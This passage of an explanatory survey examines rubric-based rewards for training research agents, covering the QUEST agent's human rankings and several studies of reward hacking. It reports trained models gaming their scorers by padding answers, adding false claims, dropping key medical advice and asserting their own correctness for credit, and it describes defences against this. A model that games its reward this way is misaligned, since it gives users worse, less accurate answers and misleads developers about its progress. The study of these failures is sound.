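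Skywork's model is a conventional reward model, which gives each text a single score. The best model of this type got only 68.1% of the pairs right. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on research reports, which suggests that developers can't simply reuse a scorer made for chatbot answers.

The language models' accuracy on pairs fell by about 25 points on average when they scored each report separately, largely because they gave so many reports an 80 or an 85. This is a drawback for training, where a judge often scores each attempt alone.

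The correct answers in this test are existing automated scores that people only filtered, so a scorer that agrees with readers more than those scores do could be marked down for it. In one comparison, on training small AI models, the rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better than reinforcement learning, another training technique. The report that explained this scored 0.56 against the other's 0.33, but all three AI judges in the error analysis chose the other report, which had better evidence on reinforcement learning. These choices count as three errors in the benchmark, though a reader might reasonably have agreed with the judges.

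### People rank an agent trained on synthetic tasks

The best evidence that training on automatic scores can produce reports people like comes from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*. Their agent learned from about 8,000 tasks for which AI models had written both the questions and the rubrics. It first imitated examples of successful research, then practised with this reward:

reward = 0.75 × rubric score + 0.25 × rubric score × share of citations supported

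For reports, the rubric score comes from a comparison with a reference report, much as in RACE. A report with a rubric score of 0.75 and 80% of its citations supported earns about 0.71. It would still earn 0.56 if none of its citations were supported, so the incentive to cite accurately is fairly weak. Citations that the checker can't verify don't count for or against the report.

Four people then ranked reports by four agents on the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, without knowing which agent wrote which:

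| Agent | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.83 |
| Google, with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

Assuming no ties, these averages imply that QUEST beat the two commercial agents somewhere between 36% and 46% of the time. That is a good result for an open model with 35 billion parameters and no human-written training tasks. On the benchmark's automated measure, QUEST had scored slightly higher than an older version of OpenAI's agent (48.2 to 47.0), so the human ranking doesn't contradict the automated one.

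QUEST clearly beat Tongyi, partly because it started from a newer base model. When Xie and colleagues applied their training method to Tongyi's base model, the resulting agent scored 45.3 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with Tongyi's 40.5. The method therefore seems to help, although people didn't rank that version.

The annotators considered readability, insight, comprehensiveness and instruction-following, the same four qualities the reward measures. Their ranking is good evidence that the agent improved on those qualities in a way people recognise, but it does not show whether QUEST's reports are more accurate. The reinforcement learning was also brief and included only 269 report-writing tasks, so the agent had limited opportunity to discover the scorer's weaknesses.

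Xie and colleagues needed several attempts to get a usable score. When a judge marked reports one at a time, about half received nearly full marks, which gave the agent little to learn from. They then had the judge declare a win, tie or loss against a reference report, but the agent lost almost every time, so it still had little to learn from. Having the judge mark both reports on a continuous scale solved this. The result still depends somewhat on the judge. When they replaced it with another model and ranked three reports on each of 45 tasks, the order stayed the same on 28.

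### When scores rise and answers get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got much less encouraging results with medical and science answers. They trained a small model on rubric scores, then had three leading AI models compare its medical answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

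On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

Some reward hacking happens because the judge gives credit too easily, for example by accepting an answer that meets only one of a criterion's two requirements. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers during training, stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

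But the 85.8% and 78.4% come from the run with the better judge, so a more careful judge isn't enough. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics, because 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Writing that a bus report should mention winter range is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing it shouldn't contain, and an agent can add a lot of those while it collects points for coverage. AI judges also often miss errors that the rubric doesn't cover. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the weights.

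*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed how rubric points add up. A model trained on ordinary medical rubrics raised its coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

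The researchers found the incentive in the reward before training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. A model that drops this advice and names a few relevant items therefore gets a higher reward.

The trained model's answers were four times as long as before, but cutting them by 42% didn't improve the score on the doctors' criteria. Padding was therefore more a symptom of the problem than its cause, and a length penalty alone would probably not solve it.

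Other results in the same study are more favorable to rubric training. In creative writing and dialogue, two AI judges with no rubric both preferred the trained model. In science, one judge strongly preferred the trained model and the other strongly preferred the original. All these answers are much shorter than a research report, whose readers expect broad coverage. For the agent trained on learned rubrics, the readability score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 44.5 to 50.8, and people ranked QUEST well partly on readability.

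So training on rubric scores doesn't always produce padding. The medical results are still a serious warning for research agents, because the coverage score alone would have looked like progress. Replacing the rubric with a scorer trained to predict public votes might not help, because voters on Search Arena tended to favour longer answers, and a scorer that learned this preference would reward padding directly.

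### Making a score harder to exploit

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a report satisfies the whole group. Suppose three equally weighted criteria cover bus charging: the number of chargers, the cost of the grid connection, and whether all the buses can charge overnight. If the points are simply added, a report that gives the first two earns two thirds of them without saying whether the buses can all charge overnight, which decides whether they can run. If the criteria form one group, the report earns nothing. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the credit if, for example, the key advice comes too late.

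With this method, the score on the doctors' criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and coverage also improved. But the score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gave cautious answers that covered little, though a patient might reasonably prefer those answers.

Other researchers try to write better criteria. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, start from documents and divide a topic into smaller questions that the documents can answer. A model then writes both the research task and the rubric from the same material, so the rubric shouldn't include requirements that are missing from the task. Their agent matched or beat a similar open agent while using about one thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

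In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent research each question before writing the criteria, which include things a good answer should not claim. This partly addresses the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In one version, the agent in training writes its own rubrics. The first round improved its results on expert reasoning questions but worsened them on research tasks, and later rounds recovered much of the loss. Because the agent is unlikely to write criteria about what it doesn't know, this version needs outside checks more than the others do.

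A stricter judge can catch some tricks. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models earned credit by asserting that their answers were correct. The researchers then required the judge to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion, and removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. This would catch a bus report whose "Winter range" section contains nothing useful, but not one that gives a false range, because the judge could quote the false figure.

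Most of these defences try to prevent reward hacking, but developers also need to detect it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers to questions unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the stronger judge's don't, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. The method also drops some criteria at random at each step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such measures don't fix defects in the rubric itself, and instead repairs those defects before training begins.

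A second AI judge can miss the same flaws as the first, so occasional comparisons by people are still useful. Under the earlier assumptions about experts' time, detecting that readers prefer the trained agent 60% of the time takes about 190 comparisons, or $1,500. That is too expensive to repeat at every training step but affordable before a release. The comparisons are a useful check only if the developer has never used those readers' votes to train the scorer.
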